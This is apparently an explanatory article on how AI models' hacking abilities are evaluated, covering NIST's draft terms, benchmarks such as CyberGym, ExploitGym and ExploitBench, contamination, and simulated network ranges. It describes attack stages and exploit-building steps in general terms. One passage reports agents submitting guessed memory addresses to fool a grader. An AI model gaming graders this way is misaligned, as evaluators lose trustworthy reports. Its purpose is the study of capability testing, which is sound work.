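# Cyber capability evaluations of AI models by direct measurement and by comparison

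## Direct measurement and performance comparison defined

Cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI model can break into computer systems. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and under what safeguards. Evaluators use two methods. In direct measurement, they let the model attack something in a setting where it can do no harm and record what it achieves. In performance comparison, they compare its score with that of human experts or another model on the same tasks. Both terms come from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from what was then a unit of NIST, the US standards agency.

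### Flaws, attacks and flags

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. For example, a web shop has a vulnerability if it doesn't check that the person asking for an invoice is the customer it belongs to. An exploit is a working means of using the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and going from one to the other can take a lot of work in well-defended software. An engineer may notice that a program mishandles some input but never manage to use that to take control of the machine.

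A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. Zero-days sell for high prices on the grey market, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute took as a sign that they are still expensive to develop and out of reach for many attackers. The difficulty of finding and exploiting flaws varies enormously, from common mistakes in websites at the easy end to flaws in operating systems and firewalls at the hard end.

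An attack on an organisation usually takes several steps. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), gets a first foothold through a flaw or by deceiving an employee (social engineering), gains greater rights on the machine (privilege escalation), moves to other machines (lateral movement), arranges to keep access (persistence), avoids detection throughout, and finally steals or destroys something. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers spell out the chain before they design any test, because a model may help a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at another. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

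A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, evaluators place it in an agent scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and repeats this for many steps. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. An agent's results depend on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, and on elicitation, the work evaluators put into prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to bring out the model's best performance.

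Many of the tests use a format from hacking competitions called capture the flag (CTF), in which the contestant has to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. In a very simple version for an agent, the evaluator puts a text file containing "cmvf-lfuumf-42" on an isolated machine and tells the agent that the flag is a readable phrase, disguised by moving every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The agent opens the file, writes code to try every shift, sees that one gives "blue-kettle-42", and submits it. A grading script compares the submission with the stored answer and records a pass, so nobody has to read or judge the agent's work. In a serious challenge, the flag sits behind a vulnerability, for instance in a file that only a server's administrator can open, so having the string proves that the attack worked.

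Solving a challenge may not prove a model's skill, because competitors often publish write-ups of challenges they have solved, and the model may have met the solution in its training data or may look it up during the test. Evaluators call this contamination. Another problem is saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a test no longer separates better models from worse ones. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, have been reaching that point quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team had decided those benchmarks were useless.

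### The two types in the NIST draft

Appendix E of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, which covers cyber misuse, divides evaluations into two types. One is direct measurement, in which a model interacts with real or realistic systems "in isolated, simulated, or otherwise non-harmful contexts". The draft gives three examples. Evaluators can collect open-source programs with known vulnerabilities and test which of those vulnerabilities the model finds. They can plant flaws in a program themselves (synthetic vulnerabilities), so that they know the right answer in advance. Or they can build a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines, and test whether the model can move laterally, keep its access and evade common defences.

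Computer security is unusual in allowing direct measurement. Evaluators in biology cannot responsibly make a pathogen to test a model's advice on it, and the same draft suggests that they substitute a safe agent with similar properties. A copy of a vulnerable server has the same vulnerabilities as the original, so an exploit that works on the copy in an isolated laboratory should work anywhere else on the same software configured in the same way.

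The draft describes two ways to score such tests automatically. One is to check an environmental objective, as in the flag example, where the agent passes only if it brings about the required state within the permitted number of messages. The other is to compare the model's answers with a known ground truth. If testers plant ten flaws in a program and the model reports twelve, seven of which match, it has found seven of the ten and raised five apparent false alarms. Some of those five could be real flaws that the testers didn't know about, but a script that checks only against the list would not count them as found.

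Direct measurement can be manual as well as automated. A security expert can attempt a real task with the model and report how much it helped. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considered this valuable for exploring what a model can do, especially with a human operator, but less suited to comparisons, because evaluators have no settled way to subtract the expert's own contribution. The institute also considered automated tests immature for social engineering, where evaluators need to measure how a person reacts.

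According to the draft, performance comparisons set a measurement against existing models or human experts to help assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. The standard example is a set of challenges from university or professional CTF competitions. These challenges are smaller and simpler than real software and are designed to be solvable and entertaining, so a score on them does not show an ability to break real systems. But they require similar skills, so a ranking on them gives some information about the ranking on real targets.

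Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, which is a record or estimate of how well or how fast people do the same task. Some evaluators then express the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a stated probability such as 80%.

Appendix C of the draft, which covers misuse of all kinds, makes a matching split, and makes it explicitly about conclusions. It classifies measurements by their environment, their grading, the degree of human involvement, their closeness to actual misuse, and the conclusion that an evaluator may draw. On the last of these it offers two possibilities:

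- An evaluator may draw an absolute conclusion when the task is representative enough of real misuse for the score to correspond directly to possible impact in the world. The example is a model that finds vulnerabilities in real-world software and builds and runs working exploits for them.
- Where the task only resembles the real thing, the evaluator may draw a relative conclusion, about how the model stands to another model or to a human baseline. The example is two models on the same CTF challenges.

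Judging danger from a relative conclusion requires outside knowledge of the comparator. For example, if a new model performs as well as an old one, readers can judge the new model's danger only if they know what attackers have been able to do with the old one.

A test counts as direct measurement under Appendix E if the model acts on a system, but it supports an absolute conclusion under Appendix C only if that system is like the ones attackers face. A toy server with one obvious hole and a flag behind it meets the first condition but not the second, so evaluators can conclude very little from it about the world outside the laboratory.

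### One score, two conclusions

In a hypothetical evaluation, an agent attempts 40 CTF challenges, each a server with a single vulnerability, and captures 28 flags.

Read as direct evidence, the score means that this model, with this scaffold and budget, found and exploited 28 of these 40 flaws. If the servers run ordinary software with flaws that once existed in the wild, the evaluator can also conclude that the model can exploit flaws of that sort, without comparing it to any other model or person. If a competition organiser wrote the servers as puzzles, the score shows only that the model is good at puzzles. In both cases 28 is a lower bound, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might have produced more.

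A performance comparison adds other results on the same challenges under the same conditions. In this example, a model already on public sale captured 27 flags and a team of professionals captured 36. The new model is hardly distinguishable from one that any attacker can already rent, and it falls short of the professionals. If the public model had captured only 8 flags, the new model would be a large step beyond what was available, even though its own 40 attempts would be the same.

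The two readings also fail under different conditions. If the older model had worked with a quarter of the budget, the comparison between the models would be unfair, but the direct reading would still be valid. Saturation also undermines the comparison. When both models capture all 40 flags, the test can no longer rank them, but it still shows that each can break into 40 servers of this kind, which may be the more alarming fact if the servers are realistic.

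The draft's treatment of CTFs fits this account. They appear under both headings of Appendix E, as a scoring method for direct measurement and as the leading example of performance comparison. In a footnote, the U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguished the scoring style from the competitions, because evaluators can write purpose-built tasks and still score them by flag. Earlier in the appendix, in its advice on threat scenarios, the institute described two common ways to define performance on a single task. One is by an objective outcome, such as whether the model exploited a given kind of vulnerability. The other is by comparison with people, such as whether the model's phishing email persuades more readers than an expert's does.

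The task still limits which conclusions an evaluator can draw. A multiple-choice quiz can never support an absolute conclusion about hacking, and a one-off session between an expert and a model is a poor basis for ranking. But "direct measurement" and "performance comparison" do not divide tests into two separate groups, even though the appendix calls them evaluation types.

### What became of the official standards

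The guidelines are voluntary, and the institute added both appendices only in the second version. It asked for comments by 15 March 2025 in the notice that accompanied that version, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. No final or replacement text seems to have followed by December 2026, so the definitions are still in draft.

The US testing standards due on 1 August 2026 come from a separate source, Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA),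 the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licensing requirement.

The administration finished the framework by the deadline but did not publish it. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft; the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could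 not determine.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot apply the NIST distinction to the NSA's threshold. They cannot tell whether it is absolute, so that a model crosses it by achieving certain things, or relative, so that a model crosses it by outdoing what is already available. They also cannot check how well the agency applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead.

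### The Frontier Model Forum's list of methods

Developers have sorted their tests by study design. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a list of five methods, with benchmarks divided into three kinds. The list does not use NIST's two terms, so the table classifies the methods by applying NIST's definitions to the Forum's descriptions.

| Method | What happens | Direct measurement? | Performance comparison? |
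|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-style exercises | An agent completes set security tasks in isolation | Yes | Yes, if every model gets the same tools and budget |
| Cyber range exercises | An agent works through a simulated network | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Knowledge benchmarks | A model answers questions about security | No, it acts on nothing | Yes |
| Capability benchmarks | An agent does practical tasks with standard scoring | Yes | Yes, this is their main use |
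| Safeguard evaluations | Testers send harmful requests and record the responses | No | Only of safeguards, not of skill |
| Red-team exercises | Security experts probe the model as they see fit | Yes, when they work on real tasks | Weakly |
| Controlled trials | People attempt tasks with and without the model | Yes, but of person and model together | Yes, between groups of people |

In NIST's terms, some of the weaknesses that the Forum finds in CTFs affect comparison and others affect direct measurement. Developers use different scaffolds and tools, which makes their results hard to compare. Evaluators tell the agent exactly what to look for, whereas a real intruder has to work out what is worth taking, which weakens the direct measurement. Public solutions in the training data undermine both kinds of evaluation. Cyber ranges resemble real networks more closely but have the same problem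 with scaffolds. They also tend to have no defenders, so a success shows what a model can do when nobody is trying to stop it.

Safeguard evaluations fit neither type because they measure how well safeguards limit harmful use, not how capable the model is. A model may refuse every harmful request and still be highly capable, or comply without being able to give useful help. For this reason, developers often test at three points, as the Frontier Model Forum describes: before adding any safeguards, to see the most the model can do; after adding them, to see how much they restrict it; and again close to release, in case late training has changed the model.

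The Forum describes red-teaming as relying on the expertise and creativity of security professionals to find behaviour that no one thought to include in a benchmark. It overlaps with the unscored expert sessions in the NIST draft and has the same drawback. Two experts will take different approaches, and if one gets further, it is hard to tell whether the model was the reason.

Controlled trials do not fit neatly into NIST's category of performance comparison, which it defines as comparing a model's results with those of experts or another model. In a trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with existing resources such as a search engine, then compare the two groups' results. Because the groups differ only in whether they have the model, a trial is the most literal test of what the model adds to what people could already do, at least for an attacker who works alongside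 it. A trial is of little use for evaluating a model that attacks on its own. Appendix C of the draft lists such "uplift studies" under human involvement and omits them from its examples of relative conclusions. NIST has since addressed them separately. On 24 November 2026, its AI centre, now called CAISSI, asked for public comment on a draft about how to run them, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

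## Tests on code with known or planted flaws

A hacking test is easiest to grade when the evaluators know where the flaw is, either because it is an old one that has been fixed or because they planted it. Old flaws are real, and there are thousands of them, but they may have appeared in the model's training data. Planted flaws avoid this problem, but they may not look much like the mistakes programmers make.

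### How an old flaw becomes a test

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, turned 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects into tests, and developers including Anthropic have since used them to assess new models. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records any that make them misbehave. Engineers call this fuzzing. For each flaw, OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that triggered it and goes on retrying that input until it stops working, a sign that someone has fixed the program. The researchers then worked in four steps:

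1. They found the fix. OSS-Fuzz had narrowed it down to one day, so they retried the input on that day's code changes, halving the range each time, until they reached the first change after which the input did nothing.
2. They restored the version from just before the fix and kept the version from just after it. They compiled both with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that halts a program when it does something unsafe, such as reading memory outside its bounds.
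3. They stated the task. A language model rewrote the programmer's note on the fix as a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The agent gets this description and the unpatched code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw.
4. They ran the agent's input on both versions. The agent passes only if the sanitizer halts the unpatched version and does not halt the patched one.

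Running an input on both the unpatched and patched programs shows whether the agent found the particular flaw being tested. If the input crashes the patched program too, the agent has found a different flaw from the one the patch fixed.

In one successful run, the agent received a description of a flaw in the routine that reads a certain image format, which required one section of the file to be too short. The agent searched the source code for the routine, found a sample image among the project's test files, and built a damaged copy. The copy did not trigger the error at first, but after the agent added a byte, the program crashed as expected. Most of the work in such a task is search, because the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines in one of those files.

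Sanitizers limit what CyberGym can cover because they catch memory errors, which occur mainly in C and C++ programs. They would miss a flaw that let a web shop's customers see each other's invoices, since nothing crashes. CVE-Bench, which other researchers published in 2025, fills some of that gap with 40 serious flaws from 26 web projects. The agent attacks a running copy of the vulnerable website, and the grader looks for one of eight harmful results, such as a changed database or an unauthorized administrator login.

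### Finding, reproducing and exploiting

In CyberGym's main task, the agent gets a rough description of a flaw and has to reproduce it, which is easier than finding one. Wang and colleagues also ran the tests without the description, so the agent had to find the flaw first. An agent built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of tests, against about 9% with the description. It did much better when they added the location of the crash, and better still when they added the patch. The setting with the patch matches a common situation in which a vendor has published a fix, many users haven't installed it, and attackers study the fix to work out what it repaired. Security specialists call a flaw at this stage an N-day, in contrast to a zero-day.

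Reproducing a flaw usually ends with a crash, which disrupts the victim but gives the attacker no control. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step, exploitation. The agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw and has to use it to run its own code on the target. The 898 tasks comprise 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each target has a newly generated secret flag that only code with forbidden privileges can read.

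*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) breaks exploitation down further, into 16 steps in five tiers. It tests agents on 41 past flaws in V8, giving them both the unpatched code and the patch. The agent first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the flaw. Next it gains a limited ability to read and write memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage, and then the same ability outside it. In the top tier, the agent takes control of the program and runs code of its choice.

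GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, reproduced flaws far more often than it exploited them. On CyberGym it reproduced 81.8% of the flaws, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In ExploitGym's first published runs, it exploited 120 of the 898, or 13%, within two hours each. On ExploitBench it reached the faulty code for all 41 flaws, triggered 27, gained some power inside the sandbox with 13, got outside the sandbox with two, and took control of the program with one. It never ran its own code under the standard set-up, but when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's own agent scaffold, it did so once, on the same flaw that had let it take control.

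An evaluator with only the CyberGym figure might have concluded that GPT-5.5 could attack most old flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then unavailable to the public, exploited 18 of the 41 V8 flaws to run its own code under the same standard set-up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, noted that many of the benchmarks first used to compare these two models were nearly saturated, which hid a large difference in exploit development. The abilities to identify and exploit flaws can also advance separately among one developer's models. Anthropic found that its later Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

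Defences built into modern software make it harder to turn a crash into an attack. ExploitGym's main runs switch several of them off, including the V8 sandbox and the shuffling of memory addresses that stops an attacker from knowing where anything is. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on and reran the successes, Mythos Preview's 157 exploits fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21. The higher figures therefore show directly what the models can do with flaws in weakly protected software, but not how many of those flaws would let a model into a properly configured machine. ExploitBench keeps the defences on, so its results apply more readily to real browsers, but it covers a single piece of software and tests only the engine, not the whole browser.

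None of these tests measure whether a model can repair a flaw, which defenders need to do. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines discovery, reproduction and patching in one benchmark of 920 past flaws from 139 projects. Grading a patch is harder than grading a crash, because the grader has to check both that the flaw is gone and that the program still works.

The scores below are the most recent comparable ones for each test. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, which succeeds GPT-5.6 Sol.

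| Test | Material | What the agent gets | What counts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in C and C++ programs | Unpatched code and a description | The input triggers the flaw before the patch and not after it | June 2026: GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8% |
| CVE-Bench | 40 flaws in web software | A running website | One of eight harmful results | At most 13% in 2025; OpenAI has since retired it as saturated |
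| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | Unpatched code, a description and the patch | Share of 16 steps, with full credit for running code | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, Claude Opus 5 70% |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws, or 869 in its newer version | Unpatched code, a description and a triggering input | The flag, captured through the intended flaw | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, Claude Mythos 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% |

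The highest possible score on ExploitGym is unknown, because nobody has working exploits for all the tasks and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. All the agents in the original study together solved 239 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of the newer version, or about 368 tasks, so the highest possible score is well above what the first results suggested, but it could still be well below 100%.

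### Marking against a list and marking by effect

All four tests measure how the agent's work affects the target. Comparing a model's reports with a list of known flaws takes less effort, but the resulting scores are easy to misread.

Suppose a model is tested on a program with 1,000 functions, the small units into which programmers divide code, and 10 of them are flawed. The model flags 58 functions, of which 8 are flawed and 50 are sound. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it caught, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, is 8 out of 58, or about 14%. A maintainer who spent an hour on each report would spend 50 hours on false reports to fix eight flaws. Accuracy, the share of all functions judged correctly, would be misleading here, because this model would score 94.8% and a model that never flagged anything would score 99%.

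Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the test material. The table uses the example's rates throughout, with the model catching 80% of the flawed functions and wrongly flagging about 5% of the sound ones.

| Flawed functions in 1,000 | Flaws caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 on average | 50 | under 2% |

A test with equal numbers of flawed and sound functions can show excellent precision for a model that would raise far too many false alarms on a real project. Recall doesn't depend on the proportion of flawed functions, but its accuracy depends on how complete and correct the list of known flaws is.

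CyberGym's runs give an idea of how often a model finds a real flaw that is missing from the benchmark's list of known flaws. Agents were supposed to reproduce the known flaws, and the scoring rule marked an input as a failure if it also crashed the patched version. Wang and colleagues counted 759 such inputs. When they tried these on the latest releases, 35 still caused crashes, which they traced to nine zero-days. Another 18 cases came from patches that had not fully fixed the original flaw.

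Grading agents by the effects they produce means evaluators don't have to judge whether a report is correct, but it misses false alarms, because agents can usually try again. An ExploitBench agent may submit as many attempts as its budget allows and keeps credit for every step it has ever demonstrated. A score of 80% on such a test doesn't measure precision, because it doesn't reflect how many wrong guesses came before the right ones.

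An effect also doesn't show which flaw produced it. Old software often has several flaws, and an agent that can't exploit the assigned one may get in through another. In ExploitGym, a second AI agent reads the record of each successful attack and judges whether it used the intended flaw. ExploitGym checked two such judges against human experts on 58 attacks. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. Counting only attacks that used the intended flaw widens the gap between the top models. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 157 of Mythos Preview's and 120 of GPT-5.5's came through the intended flaw.

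The right count depends on the purpose of the test. The stricter count suits a controlled comparison, or a maintainer who wants to know how dangerous one flaw is. For direct evidence of what a model can break into, the flag count is at least as informative, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. Some of the extra flags came from agents that abandoned the assigned flaw as a dead end and searched for new ones.

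Graders can misjudge even a simple crash. SEC-bench Pro is another set of past flaws in JavaScript engines, and its public grader tries to confirm that a crash comes from the intended part of the code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this grader was too inaccurate at tracing causes, which capped the scores models could reach. OpenAI added an agent that repairs the target files and checks whether the model's input still works.

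Agents may also try to fool the grader. In ExploitBench, the grader generates random secrets for each round, and an exploit earns credit only if it works in three rounds with different memory layouts. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, either leaked or guessed, and all of them failed when the layout changed. An exploit that works in only two of the three rounds earns no credit, although a real attacker might still find it useful.

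### Planting flaws

Planted flaws have no published write-up describing them, but planting them by hand is slow. In 2016, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published LAVA, a method for planting them automatically. LAVA runs a program on a sample input and tracks each byte of the input through the program. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, which can be changed without altering the path the program takes through its code. It then adds code later in that path that makes a memory access go wrong if those bytes have one particular value. Ordinary inputs do not trigger the flaw, but LAVA also produces an input that does. The researchers could put thousands of flaws into real programs this way and measure what share of them a bug-finding tool caught.

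Each of LAVA's flaws, however, was triggered only when the input matched a specific value. Later fuzzers that were good at working out such values found nearly all the flaws in the best-known LAVA test set. These fuzzers had also improved in general, but their near-perfect scores did not mean that they would find nearly all the flaws in ordinary software, where many flaws have no such trigger.

The largest test with planted flaws so far was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted realistic flaws in widely used open-source projects. The flaw could be anywhere in the code base in some tasks, while in others it came with a recent change to the code. A system had to prove a flaw with an input that triggered it, and could then submit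 a patch, which the organisers tested to check that the program still worked.

DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws. Finding these real flaws in the same projects suggests that the systems had not simply learned to recognise the organisers' work. Recall cannot be calculated for the real flaws, because nobody knows how many the systems missed. The scores measure whole systems, which combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, rather than any one model.

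*HonestCyberEval* (2024) tested models more directly, using an altered version of Nginx, a popular web server, from an earlier round of the same competition. It measured how many planted flaws a model could trigger and at what cost. The models received the source files that contained the flaw and the name of the sanitizer they had to set off. This information made the task closer to reproducing a flaw than to finding one, even though the flaws were new to the models.

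When testers plant a flaw in a public project, an agent that can get the original code can compare it with the altered copy and see exactly what changed. Testers have to keep the agent offline or make enough harmless changes to hide the harmful one, and a model that remembers the original well may still notice it. Planted flaws are also new only until testers publish them with solutions, after which later models may train on them.

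The loss of realism is harder to measure. A person who plants a flaw wants it to be fair, so it usually has one clear cause and a known way to trigger it. Flaws that survive for years in real software often depend on several pieces of code that are each harmless alone, and the people who discover them may not know at first whether they can be exploited. A high score on planted flaws is strong evidence that a model can recognise and prove common types of mistake, but weaker evidence that it can find flaws that human reviewers have missed for years. To test that ability, evaluators need current software, as in the FrontierCyber tests that Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes.

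### Contamination and the perfect score on ExploitBench

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tried. Four months earlier, no public model had run its own code on more than one of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites contamination concerns as the reason for building a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws. These flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on the new version.

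In the system card, OpenAI also described one case of recall. Astra had the description and patch of a V8 flaw from 2023 but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, used it to sketch a technique, and ran its own code with that technique. Under ExploitBench's rules, running code earns full credit for the task.

Lee and Brumley considered memorisation when they designed the benchmark. They argued that the random secrets and changing memory layouts would stop an agent from succeeding with a copied exploit, and they saw models drawing on general techniques, much as a human expert does. Their safeguards do work against copied addresses, but Astra succeeded without copying one. It recalled which other part of the old software was weak and did the rest of the work itself. A judge like the one in ExploitGym could have rejected that success.

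So contamination affected the score, but it may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

The first difference is in the scoring. For the original version, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and counted the best results. A score of 100% means that Astra ran its own code at least once on every flaw. The figure for the new version can't be a count of the same kind. With 20 flaws, the share that a model exploited at least once would have to be a multiple of 5%, and 39.0% is not. It must be an average over repeated attempts or targets, or include partial credit. This can make a large difference. If a model succeeded in 39% of its attempts at every flaw, and each attempt was independent of the others, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws:

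1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 0.92

The real figure would be lower, since some flaws are harder than others and a model that fails on one four times will probably fail again. But some of the 61 points may come from counting averages instead of best results.

The new material is probably harder too. All 20 flaws are in recent stable releases of Chrome, and the agent has to attack official Chrome builds as well as the standalone V8 engine. OpenAI warned that some of the flaws may not let an attacker run code under the test's conditions, so even a perfect agent might score below 100%. The older flaws had been public for longer, so people had time to publish techniques for exploiting them, which makes those flaws both easier and more contaminated.

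GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are consistent with the new version being harder. Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, and OpenAI attributed part of the drop to a limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. With fewer restrictions, Sol scored 11.5%, still 85% below its old score, while Astra's score fell by 61%. A harder test explains this difference more simply than contamination alone, because weaker models tend to lose more when tasks get harder. If contamination were the only cause, a larger share of Sol's original score than of Astra's would have to have come from memory, which is possible.

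A better way to isolate contamination is to compare similar tasks from before and after a model's cutoff. Wang and colleagues did this for CyberGym with four models from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the flaws disclosed before its cutoff and 12.5% of those disclosed after it. GPT-5 and o4-mini also did about equally well on both. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but with only 142 newer flaws, that drop could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that contamination had little effect, but their samples were too small to rule out a moderate one. These models also solved so few tasks that they had little to gain from memory. A model that can both recall a flaw and build a difficult exploit from it benefits far more, so the result doesn't show how much contamination affects Astra.

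The same comparison would be hard to do on ExploitBench. It would ideally use a model whose training ended before any of the flaws in either version became public, because any drop in that model's score could only come from differences in difficulty or scoring. Models that old rarely get further than causing a crash, so they would score close to zero on both versions. OpenAI could instead score both versions the same way and have human specialists rate the difficulty of each flaw without knowing which version it came from.

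The 39% score is the one to use for judging what Astra can do with a newly disclosed flaw in V8, and it is a lower bound. Astra also found and used two zero-days during that evaluation, which it can't have learned about from published reports. The 100% score still matters to people who run old software, because an exploit that a model remembers works as well on an unpatched browser as one it invents.

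## Tests in simulated networks

An exploit gets an attacker into one machine, but the attacker's target is usually on another. To reach it, the attacker has to find out what else is on the network, collect passwords and access rights, and recover when something goes wrong. A cyber range is a simulated network that tests these skills together. Evaluators place the agent at one point in the network, set a goal somewhere else and record how far the agent gets.

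### What a range adds to single challenges

In an invented example, a range has six machines. The agent starts on an employee's laptop and has to copy a customer database. A firewall blocks the laptop from the database server and lets in only the administrator's workstation. The agent searches a shared file server and finds an old document containing a password the administrator still uses. It logs in to the workstation with that password and copies the database from there. The other two machines, a print server and a test server, contain nothing useful, but the agent may waste hours on them because it can't rule them out in advance.

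None of these steps is difficult, and an agent might pass a separate challenge on each one. It could still fail the range, for instance by losing track of the password before it reaches the workstation, or by never giving up on the test server.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, started with CTF challenges and then moved to ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why. Most CTF challenges run on Linux servers, while company networks are full of Windows machines. A challenge has at most a handful of containers (lightweight simulated computers), and each can reach all the others, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Challenges also have few false leads and require little reconnaissance. Ghanem pointed out that much of the work these challenges leave out is too boring for a competition, but he thought it was probably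 where evaluators could learn most about how models differ from people.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well at single tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branch in the plan, or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. The failures it describes suggest the opposite, since a model that passes every task but can't combine them is less dangerous than its scores imply. Single-task scores also don't show when a model has learned to combine the tasks.

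### How evaluators build a range

AISI runs the machines on its simulated networks, called hosts, as virtual machines on powerful physical servers, because the container tools used for CTFs work poorly with Windows and with realistic monitoring software. Firewalls divide the hosts into segments, so an agent has to take over one machine to reach the next.

Some tools generate ranges automatically from a stock of standard weaknesses. Ghanem thought this made it very hard to give a network a coherent story, in which a document in one place reveals how another part is arranged. Ranges made for training people are a better starting point, but many were built to demonstrate one vulnerability and offer little else to try. He suspected that good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

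Designers also have to decide where the agent starts. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges started the attacker inside the network, because there are many ways to get in and the institute was more interested in what happens next. This saves effort, but completing such a range is no evidence that a model can break in by itself.

In most ranges, the designers plant an attack path, a chain of weaknesses that leads to the goal. They can then carry out the attack themselves before testing any model, which proves that the range can be solved. Without that proof, a score of zero could mean either that the agent is too weak or that the range has no solution.

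Finally, the designers need to score partial progress, because nearly every early model would have scored zero if the range had recorded only complete attacks. They divide the path into steps or milestones and check each one automatically. The check can look for a flag or, as Ghanem suggested, for the effect that a real attacker would want, such as data leaving the network or a change in a simulated industrial controller.

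Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a full offensive operation takes weeks or months of expert effort. Even the largest ranges described here require far less.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, the agent has to attack a simulated small company network and steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack path of 32 steps in nine milestones, which include stealing credentials, moving between hosts and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The agent gets the standard tools of a security tester.

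In April 2026, AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. It has also published a figure of 14 hours and does not seem to have explained the difference. Two estimates for a job this long could easily differ by six hours, depending on how many dead ends the estimator allows for. The discrepancy doesn't affect AISI's time horizons, which it calculates from a separate set of shorter tasks. The two figures support only the conclusion that The Last Ones would take an expert two or three working days.

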